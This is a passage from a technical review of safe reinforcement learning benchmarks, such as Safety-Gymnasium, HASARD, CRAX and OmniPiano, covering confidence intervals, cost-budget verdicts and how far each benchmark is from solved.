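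Suppose five players stay within the budget and average 30, 34, 38, 42 and 46. Their mean is 38, with a 95 per cent interval from about 30 to 46, so we can't conclude that an agent that earns 42 beats the average person. The best player's 46 gives the most useful lower bound on the best safe score. But the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high, so that player should record new episodes before anyone relies on the 46.

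### Twenty seeds in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured how many seeds a comparison on CRAX needs. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on all eight Level 1 tasks, then calculated the half-width of the 95 per cent interval around the mean. Averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost, the half-width was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Further seeds narrowed the interval much less, and the main CRAX experiments use ten.

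The usual formula for such an interval, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, helps to explain the early improvement:

mean ± t × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and t is a multiplier that accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from only a few runs. t ÷ √n is about 9 for two runs, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five, 0.7 for ten and 0.5 for twenty. The textbook treats a result from a single seed as anecdotal.

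The averages combine tasks with very different distances. With ten seeds, the distance was about 5 per cent on Point Goal and Point Circle but 30 per cent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30 per cent with 20 seeds, because a run occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

An interval can also be narrow by chance. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. As a further caution, the table compares returns from another CRAX experiment, which used three seeds, with those from the main ten-seed experiment, for the same settings and 500 million training steps.

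| Method | Point Goal, 3 seeds | Point Goal, 10 seeds | Reacher Reach, 3 seeds | Reacher Reach, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 34.5 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| PPOPID | 34.6 | 34.0 | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| P3O | 34.5 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 37.2 | 120.7 | 149.4 |
| PPOSauté | 34.6 | 33.9 | 24.8 | 176.6 |

The two experiments agree closely on Point Goal, but on Reacher Reach, PPOSauté goes from last place to first. All five methods scored lower with three seeds, so luck may not be the only difference between the experiments.

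If HASARD's results vary as much as CRAX's do on average, scores from five seeds are uncertain by about 22 per cent. PPOPID's score of 8.99 on Level 1 of Armament Burden could then be as high as 11, far below the human player's 18.60. But its score of 26.51 on Level 1 of Detonator's Dilemma could be as high as 32.3, which is above the player's 31.54.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed reporting intervals from a stratified bootstrap. A program repeatedly draws runs at random from the existing ones, separately for each task and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the overall score each time. The middle 95 per cent of these scores form the interval. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, and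 the t formula where the distribution of scores suits it.

### Is a cost of 5.65 over a budget of 5?

HASARD's human player averaged a cost of 5.65 over ten episodes on Level 1 of Remedy Rush, where the budget is 5. The published results don't include the standard deviation between episodes, so this calculation assumes it was 3. It would be about 2.4 if the player picked up each poison item independently of the others, but the higher value allows for some layouts being harder than others.

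For ten episodes, t is 2.26, and the 95 per cent interval is:

5.65 ± 2.26 × 3 ÷ √10 = 5.65 ± 2.15

The player's true average cost could therefore be anywhere from about 3.5 to 7.8, so we can't tell whether the player is safe. The next table repeats the calculation for other assumed standard deviations. Its last column shows how many episodes would put the whole interval above 5 if the average stayed at 5.65.

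| Assumed standard deviation | Interval from ten episodes | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 to 6.4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4.2 to 7.1 | 39 |
| 3 | 3.5 to 7.8 | 85 |
| 5 | 2.1 to 9.2 | 230 |

The measured average would probably move as the player recorded more episodes. With a standard deviation of 3 and a true average of 5.65, 85 episodes would settle the question only about half the time, and about 170 would raise that to 80 per cent. Recording 170 episodes would take less than three hours of play, which is little work compared with training an agent.

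The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between a policy's cost and the budget. With the same assumed standard deviation, a single policy with PPOPID's cost of 5.12 on Level 2 of Collateral Damage would need about 2,400 episodes to show that it was really over budget. The published average of five runs would show this only if the standard deviation between runs were below 0.1.

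Many recent papers also judge safety from the average cost alone. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the standard rule for agents that learn from recorded data, under which a policy counts as safe if its average cost is at or below the limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies a similar rule to results from three seeds, three cost limits and 20 evaluation episodes.

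Policies whose average cost is close to the limit need more episodes. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) starts with 256 episodes for each policy and adds batches of 256, up to 2,048, while the average cost is within two standard errors of the limit. Checking after every batch makes it more likely that a borderline result will look clear by chance, so the error rate for these policies is higher than two standard errors would suggest. Even so, this is much better than using the same small sample for every policy.

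Small samples can give the right answer. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) retested 15 safe-or-unsafe verdicts with 2,000 episodes instead of 100, and none changed.

### Rare accidents and bad runs

The interval calculation can fail badly if accidents are rare and severe. Suppose a policy has a cost of 2 in 98 per cent of episodes and 200 in the rest. Its true average is 5.96, over a budget of 5. But ten episodes have an 82 per cent chance of containing no accident, in which case the measured average would be 2 with a standard deviation of zero, and the policy would appear to be well within budget.

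*Certified Safety Curation* treats the chance that an episode exceeds the budget separately from the average cost. Counting the episodes that exceeded the budget is enough to put an upper limit on that chance. If none of ten episodes did, the true chance could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With none out of 100, the limit falls to 3 per cent. A guaranteed limit on the average cost needs more episodes because it also has to allow for how large an unseen accident could be.

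Averaging over seeds can hide a bad run in the same way. If five runs have costs of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21, their average meets a budget of 5. A random mixture of the five policies would be safe on average, so their average return is still a valid lower bound on the best safe score. But someone who trained the method once would have a one-in-five chance of getting a policy with about four times the budgeted cost. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating a bound on the violation rate of each trained policy separately.

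The interquartile mean, a common remedy for noisy returns, makes the problem worse for costs. It averages only the middle half of the scores, and Agarwal and colleagues found that it needs fewer runs than the median to give a precise result. For the five costs above, it is 1 because it discards the run that went wrong.

*CORE-RL* (2026) tests each trained policy for 10,000 episodes in every configuration, but trains each algorithm with only one seed. This gives a precise result for each policy and is a sound way to check a finished agent before using it. It provides little evidence about the training method, though, because a single seed can't show whether the next training run would be as safe.

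### Settings can matter more than seeds

Intervals over seeds show how much a method's results vary at fixed settings, which may be poor. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on three Level 1 tasks, with three seeds and 300 million steps. The table shows returns on Point Push, with costs in brackets, for three values of PPO's clipping fraction.

| Method | Clip 0.3, the default | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
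|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 (24.6) | 74.7 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPOPID | 31.4 (25.2) | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 66.7 (25.4) | 82.1 (25.9) |

Lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the scores of all three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The entropy coefficient sets how much an agent is rewarded for keeping its choices varied. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 brought the scores to between 70 and 75, and setting it to zero cut them to between 4 and 10. These changes are much larger than even a 30 per cent uncertainty from seeds.

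The best known safe score and any score measured against PPO therefore depend on how much tuning the researchers did. PPOLag's return, normalised against PPO's default return of 64.5, is 0.39 before tuning and 1.26 after. Running more seeds with the default clip would not have revealed this difference.

Costs varied much less. PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the budget in all but one configuration on Point Goal and Point Push. Even that variation is enough to change a verdict, because some costs in the table are above 25 and others are below it. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reviews evidence that settings, and even the number of episodes, can change how algorithms rank, and that the effect of settings differs between environments.

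### Training scores and test scores

An agent's cost at the end of training may also differ from its cost in a separate test. *SafeOR-Gym* compares the last round of training with ten evaluation episodes. It calls a difference significant if it exceeds 100 in absolute terms and 30 per cent in relative terms. Six of the eight main environments had at least one significant difference.

| Environment | Large difference in cost | Large difference in reward |
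|---|---|---|
| InvMgmtEnv | P3O | SACPID |
| SchedMaintEnv-v0 | P3O, FOCOPS | None |
| SchedMaintEnv-v1 | P3O, FOCOPS | None |
| UCEnv | SACLag | None |
| GridStorageEnv | SACPID, SACLag | None |
| BlendingEnv | P3O, FOCOPS | P3O, DDPGLag, SACLag |

Ramanujam and her co-authors suggest that P3O's penalty may adapt too slowly or unstably, and that SACLag and DDPGLag may suffer from learning on stored experience that no longer matches their current policy. TRPOLag and CPO had no large differences in these environments, but both had a large difference in cost in the additional air separation task.

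A threshold of 100 is too coarse for judging safety. A rise in cost from 20 to 110 wouldn't count as significant, even though it would take an agent from within the budget of 25 to more than four times that budget. The two chemical plant environments had no large differences, but their evaluation costs were only 71 to 84, so a difference above 100 would have required a training cost of at least 171.

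*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* recommends stating which environments were used for training and which for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and comparing algorithms only on the evaluation environments. For HASARD, this could mean reserving a set of random layouts for the final test and testing the human player on the same layouts.

### A rule for reporting

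A results table should give an interval for cost as well as for return. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) does this with five seeds per task. It reports one cost of 24.6, with an interval from about 20 to 34, and another of 25.6, with an interval from about 24 to 32. A strict limit of 25 would pass the first result and fail the second, but the intervals show no clear difference between them.

The paper should also state its test for "within budget" before giving the results. A simple test has three outcomes.

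| 95 per cent interval for average cost | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely at or below the budget | Within budget |
| Partly above and partly below | Undecided |
| Entirely above the budget | Over budget |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) provides a precedent from language models. Its algorithm chooses a candidate model with one part of the data and tests it on another. It returns the model only if a high-confidence upper bound on unsafe behaviour meets the constraint, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". Separate test data matter for games too, because a policy chosen for its low measured cost may have had lucky episodes.

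If a policy passes, the lower end of its return interval is a cautious lower bound on the best safe score. If the intervals are accurate, the upper end of a 95 per cent cost interval is too low about 2.5 per cent of the time, and the lower end of a 95 per cent return interval is too high equally often. Both bounds are therefore correct together at least 95 per cent of the time.

A table with many verdicts needs wider intervals. HASARD's human reference has 18 costs, and if each interval has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing the true cost, the chance of at least one miss is 60 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of verdicts, which keeps the chance of any miss at or below 5 per cent. *CORE-RL* applies this correction across its test configurations.

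Lagrangian methods make a verdict harder to reach because they train policies towards a cost exactly at the budget. If the budget is 5 and a policy's true cost is also 5, the verdict will usually remain undecided however many episodes researchers record. Researchers can announce a tolerance in advance, such as 5 per cent, or train the agent for a slightly lower budget. If the standard deviation is 3, a policy that averages 4.5 needs about 140 episodes to pass the test.

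## Which safe reinforcement learning benchmarks are still open

No safe reinforcement learning benchmark is solved on every task. On some tasks, such as running under a speed limit, agents have almost no reward left to gain. On others, the best published safe agent gets less reward than an agent that stood still in nine episodes out of ten and ignored the safety cost in the tenth.

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium can be judged together because Safety-Gymnasium includes Safety Gym's tasks. Safety Gym depends on software that lost support after 2021. Ji and colleagues adjusted the Point and Car robots in Safety-Gymnasium to stop them oscillating, so scores from 2019 aren't exactly comparable.

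### Running under a speed limit

Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks are the closest to finished, and a short calculation shows this without any reference agent. In the standard versions of these simulated robots, each step earns a fixed bonus h for staying upright plus w times the forward speed, minus a charge for effort. A robot that runs exactly at the speed limit v for all 1,000 steps therefore earns at most:

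1,000 × (h + w × v)

The ant and the hopper have h = 1 and w = 1. The humanoid has h = 5 and w = 1.25, and the half-cheetah has no bonus and w = 1. The table uses the speed limits that Tomilin and colleagues list for CRAX. The ant's limit is the same in Safety-Gymnasium. The safe returns come from *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026), which quotes the result of the best algorithm on each task from SafePO, the library that Ji's group released with Safety-Gymnasium. Those agents had a budget of 25 and trained for 10 million steps.

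| Robot | Speed limit (m/s) | Return at the limit | Best safe return (cost) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2.62 | 3,620 | 3,297 (23.6) | 91% |
| Half-cheetah | 3.21 | 3,210 | 3,337 (1.1) | 104% |
| Hopper | 0.74 | 1,740 | 1,716 (5.4) | 99% |
| Humanoid | 1.41 | 6,763 | 6,621 (0.0) | 98% |

The budget allows a robot to break the limit in 25 of 1,000 steps. An ant that ran at twice the limit in those steps would gain about 66 points, or 2 per cent, so the allowance hardly changes the calculation. The half-cheetah's score shouldn't be possible at a cost of 1.1, which suggests that the published run used slightly different rules, so the estimates are accurate only to within a few per cent.

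Even so, the hopper and humanoid tasks have very little room left for improvement, and the ant task has about a tenth. The ant task looked only half solved when PPO was the reference, because PPO gets most of its extra return by breaking the speed limit.

### Goal, Push and Button

The navigation tasks have no such formula. Button adds moving obstacles, which the robot has to avoid on its way to the lit button. The table gives recent safe results, with costs in brackets. The reference is MPO, an unconstrained method that Milosevic and colleagues trained for a million steps. The Level 2 results come from *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), whose main comparison contains only safe methods.

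| Task | Safe agent | Training steps | Budget | Return (cost) | MPO return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Best in SafePO | 10 million | 25 | 19.0 (22.9) | 28.0 (56.5) |
| Point Goal | AS-SAC | 3 million | 25 | 18.1 (23.3) | 28.0 (56.5) |
| Point Push | Best in SafePO | 10 million | 25 | 4.4 (23.5) | 6.3 (36.3) |
| Point Push | VT-MPO | 1 million | 25 | 1.8 (13.4) | 6.3 (36.3) |
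| Car Button | Best in SafePO | 10 million | 25 | 0.1 (11.9) | 26.0 (250) |
| Point Goal, Level 2 | SB-TRPO | 20 million | 0 | 2.4 (18) | – |
| Car Goal, Level 2 | SB-TRPO | 20 million | 0 | 2.1 (18) | – |
| Point Push, Level 2 | SB-TRPO | 20 million | 0 | 0.43 (8.0) | – |
| Car Push, Level 2 | SB-TRPO | 20 million | 0 | 0.53 (14) | – |

AS-SAC and VT-MPO, new methods from Milosevic and colleagues, treat every unsafe step as a chance that the episode ends there, instead of tracking total cost. A step with cost c multiplies the weight on its own reward and all later rewards by e^(−λc). At λ = 0.9, the final value in these experiments, one step with a cost of 1 cuts those weights by 59 per cent. The agent has no cost budget to aim for, so its total cost can finish far below or far above 25. AS-SAC's cost was 0.4 with the ant and 311 in Car Button. Its Point Goal cost was 23.3 with an uncertainty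 of 11.4, so that result is best treated as undecided.

The best safe agents reach about 70 per cent of MPO's score in Point Goal and Point Push, and almost none of it in Car Button. MPO had a tenth of their training, so its score may not be the highest possible. AS-SAC scored 2,779 with the ant after a million steps, while MPO scored only 1,136.

A lower bound is more useful here. *SafeDreamer* (2023), a paper about an agent that learns to predict its surroundings, points out that the robots start in a safe place and can satisfy the constraint by staying put. An agent could therefore follow MPO's policy in some episodes and stand still in the rest. If standing still earns and costs nothing, the best such mixture has a return of:

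MPO's return × 25 ÷ MPO's cost

This gives 12.4 in Point Goal, 4.3 in Point Push and 2.6 in Car Button. The trained safe agents clearly outscore the mixture in Point Goal, but in Point Push they beat it by only 0.1 after 10 million training steps. In Car Button, the mixture scores 26 times as much as the best agent in SafePO. Moving obstacles may sometimes hit a parked car, which would slightly lower the mixture's score, but Car Button is clearly far from solved.

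### What a learned model adds

SafeDreamer's results are better than these on the easiest level. Its agent trains a world model, a network that predicts the next observation, reward and cost from past observations and actions. The agent can then try out actions in the model without having an accident in the simulator.

One version plans before every step. It samples many short action sequences and predicts the reward and cost of each. If enough of them have a predicted cost below the limit, it picks the ones with the highest predicted reward from that group. Otherwise, it picks the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples new sequences close to the chosen ones, repeats the process several times, and carries out only the first action of the resulting plan. Another version skips this planning and uses a Lagrangian method to train a policy on imagined 15-step sequences.

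After 2 million steps using only camera images, SafeDreamer had almost no cost. It also earned as much reward on Level 1 of Point Goal and Point Push as DreamerV3, an unconstrained agent with the same kind of world model. Over five image-based tasks, the version of SafeDreamer without planning earned about the same reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent with a world model, with 94.3 per cent less cost.

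A policy with almost no cost is also safe at a budget of 25, so these results are valid lower bounds on the best safe score there too. If DreamerV3 was well trained, they mean that staying safe reduces reward very little on these two levels. They don't prove that either level is solved, because DreamerV3's return may be below the best safe score.

In the Push task, a good agent can miss a better strategy. The robot moves the box fastest by wedging its head into a gap in the middle of the box. The version that trains on imagined sequences learned to do this, but the planning versions struggled, possibly because their plans were too short. In Point Button, the planning versions earned more reward, perhaps because they can anticipate moving obstacles.

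*SafeDreamer* also includes a planner that uses the true simulator instead of a learned model, which is the closest these tasks have to a computed optimum. Even this planner had trouble staying safe in Point Button. Its score is not an upper bound, because it planned only a short way ahead and did not estimate the cost beyond that point. The main comparisons in all three papers are between agents and include no human player or proven optimum.

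### Zero cost on the second level

Level 2 has more hazards, and Wagner, Kanwar and Ong set the budget there to zero. They argue that a positive budget makes no sense when any violation would be a catastrophe. When a policy is unsafe, CPO uses its whole next update to reduce cost. SB-TRPO calculates the largest cost reduction that an update of the permitted size could achieve, then requires only 75 per cent of it, which leaves some freedom to improve reward.

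On Level 2 of Point Goal, SB-TRPO had no violations in 68 per cent of episodes. C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, had the highest share of violation-free episodes among the eleven methods, at 88 per cent, but its return was −2.5. A robot that never moved would have a higher return and a larger share of episodes without violations.

These agents also look weak at the usual budget of 25. SB-TRPO earned a reward of 2.4 at a cost of 18. Six of the ten other methods also had an average cost below 25, but none of those six earned more than 0.11. FOCOPS earned 6.5 at a cost of 88, so a mixture of FOCOPS and standing still would earn about 1.8 within the budget, a little less than SB-TRPO.

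Violations were much rarer on some other tasks. SB-TRPO avoided them in 99 per cent of episodes in Car Circle and in all episodes with the hopper, but its return with the hopper was only 860. The hopper can avoid violations by running just below the speed limit, so the best safe score is still close to 1,740, about twice SB-TRPO's return. A task can be nearly solved at one budget and half solved at another, even when the budget hardly changes the best safe score.

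Wagner and colleagues also gave the other methods a budget of 15. In the velocity tasks and Car Circle, the agents became less safe and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

### HASARD after PPO-SDLA

HASARD is still mostly open. PPO-SDLA, the Lagrangian method from Yu and colleagues, beat the human player within budget in six of 18 cases, but only one of those six, Level 1 of Precipice Plunge, also seems to be solved in the strict sense.

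The other 12 cases are open by either standard, though the human player had extra controls. The largest gap is on Level 3 of Armament Burden, where further progress may require better exploration rather than better handling of cost.

### CRAX: open, and provably so

P3O won eight cases in CRAX and FOCOPS won six, but these totals don't show how specialised the two methods are. FOCOPS is the strongest on most navigation tasks, but it barely learns to walk. It scored 877 on Level 1 of Walker Pathway, where P3O scored 9,137, and 0.4 on Level 1 of Spider Lift, where P3O scored 16.6. A later method could therefore win more cases than either without beating the best known score on any of them.

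Unconstrained PPO had two wins, on Level 1 of Humanoid Height and Level 2 of Walker Pathway, and happened to stay within the budget on both. On Walker Pathway, PPO earned 10,434 at a cost of 21.8, and the best safe method earned 7,461. It would be odd if safety constraints had reduced the return by 28 per cent on a level where PPO stayed within the budget without them. But the gap could be chance, because scores on the first level of this task are uncertain by about 30 per cent even with ten seeds. On Humanoid Height, SACLag, a safe method that the count of wins leaves out, earned 4,988, close to PPO's 5,230.

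Level 3 leaves the most room for improvement. Mixing published policies is enough to show this, so no human player or solver is needed. The last column of the table gives the highest return from mixing two published policies so that their average cost is 25.

| Level 3 task | Winning safe return (cost) | PPO return (cost) | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 56.0 (23.5) | 25.7 (192.7) | 59.7 |
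| Point Push | 40.8 (24.3) | 49.5 (461.3) | 40.8 |
| Point Circle | 57.7 (24.0) | 127.5 (99.4) | 66.8 |
| Reacher Reach | 125.4 (24.2) | 206.2 (105.6) | 139 |
| Walker Pathway | 4,303 (8.9) | 11,025 (36.7) | 8,196 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 903 (4.2) | 2,583 (606.5) | 2,210 |
| Humanoid Height | 2,753 (5.4) | 3,868 (53.8) | 4,795 |
| Spider Lift | 0.1 (1.4) | 15.6 (135.9) | 3.9 |

In Humanoid Velocity, for example, CRPO earned a return of 2,846 at a cost of 36.3, and PPOCost earned 887 at a cost of 1.5. An agent that followed CRPO's policy in about two thirds of episodes and PPOCost's in the rest would meet the cost budget on average and earn 2,210, more than twice the winner's return. On four of the eight tasks, this kind of mixture earns at least 70 per cent more than the winner.

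If the published averages are accurate, the mixtures are valid lower bounds, even though no designer would want a robot that moves recklessly every few episodes. The winners in Walker Pathway, Humanoid Velocity and Humanoid Height also used little of their cost budget, between 4 and 9 out of 25. Tomilin and colleagues noticed this in Walker Pathway and called the policies overly conservative.

CRAX is harder still from camera images. Every method tested failed on five of the eight Level 1 tasks, and none learned to push the block in Point Push when the camera was outside the robot. SafeDreamer learned Safety-Gymnasium's versions of Point Goal and Point Push from images in 2 million steps, whereas the CRAX agents had 500 million. The tasks differ, because CRAX has more goals and packs its hazards more densely into a walled arena. Tomilin and colleagues also tested no agents with a learned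 world model, so their result is evidence about PPO and its relatives rather than image-based learning in general.

### OmniPiano

The newest benchmark is *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated robot hands play the piano. Between one and five hands have to press the right keys at the times given in a musical score. The benchmark's 480 safe task settings combine pieces and hands with four kinds of constraint. The constraints limit the range of some joints, the power of the motors, the force of collisions between hands, or the power of a thumb that the task treats as injured.

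The reference is again unconstrained PPO. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained it and four safe methods to play "The Great Gate of Kiev" from *Pictures at an Exhibition* with two, three or four hands. They used three seeds, and each run lasted 5 million steps. The cost measured how far the hands exceeded a power limit, and the budget was 14.4 per episode. With four hands, the safe agents earned less reward and had more difficulty reducing the cost.

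This doesn't show that having more joints to control is enough on its own to make safe learning harder. The power allowance was the same for every number of hands, so four hands had to share the amount available to two, and the best achievable safe score may be lower with four. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger control problem.

*OmniPiano* has a natural maximum score, which most benchmarks lack. Its F1 score combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that the agent pressed, and a perfect performance scores 1. Without a safety limit, trained agents reached 0.88 on Satie's slow *Gymnopédie No. 1* but only 0.45 on "The Great Gate of Kiev" and 0.28 on Chopin's "Winter Wind". PPO's return is therefore a poor ceiling for safe agents, because ordinary learning is still far from playing these pieces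 well. The maximum of 1 is only an upper bound, because a perfect score may be impossible under a tight power limit.

Xu and colleagues also tested agents built on large language models, including GPT-6 Astra, on the standard tasks. These agents improved quickly over ten attempts and outscored reinforcement learning on "Winter Wind" with five hands, but their results varied more between attempts.

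### Verdicts

The benchmarks offer different kinds of evidence, so the table states which meaning of "solved" each verdict uses.

| Benchmark | Verdict | Meaning of "solved" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium | Partly solved | An estimated best safe score for velocity tasks, an unconstrained reference for the others | The hopper and humanoid are near their ceilings at a budget of 25. SafeDreamer matches DreamerV3 on Level 1 of Point Goal and Point Push. Car Button and the Level 2 Goal and Push tasks remain hard. |
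| HASARD | Mostly open | The human player's return, within the budget | PPO-SDLA passed the player in 6 of 18 cases. |
| CRAX | Open | The best safe score | Mixtures of published policies beat the Level 3 winner by at least 70% on four of eight tasks. |
| SafeOR-Gym | Partly solved, by a loose standard | A reward within 35% of a computed optimum and a violation below 25 | Five of the eight main environments passed. |
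| OmniPiano | Open | Accurate playing within the cost budget | Even without a safety limit, agents play the harder pieces badly. |
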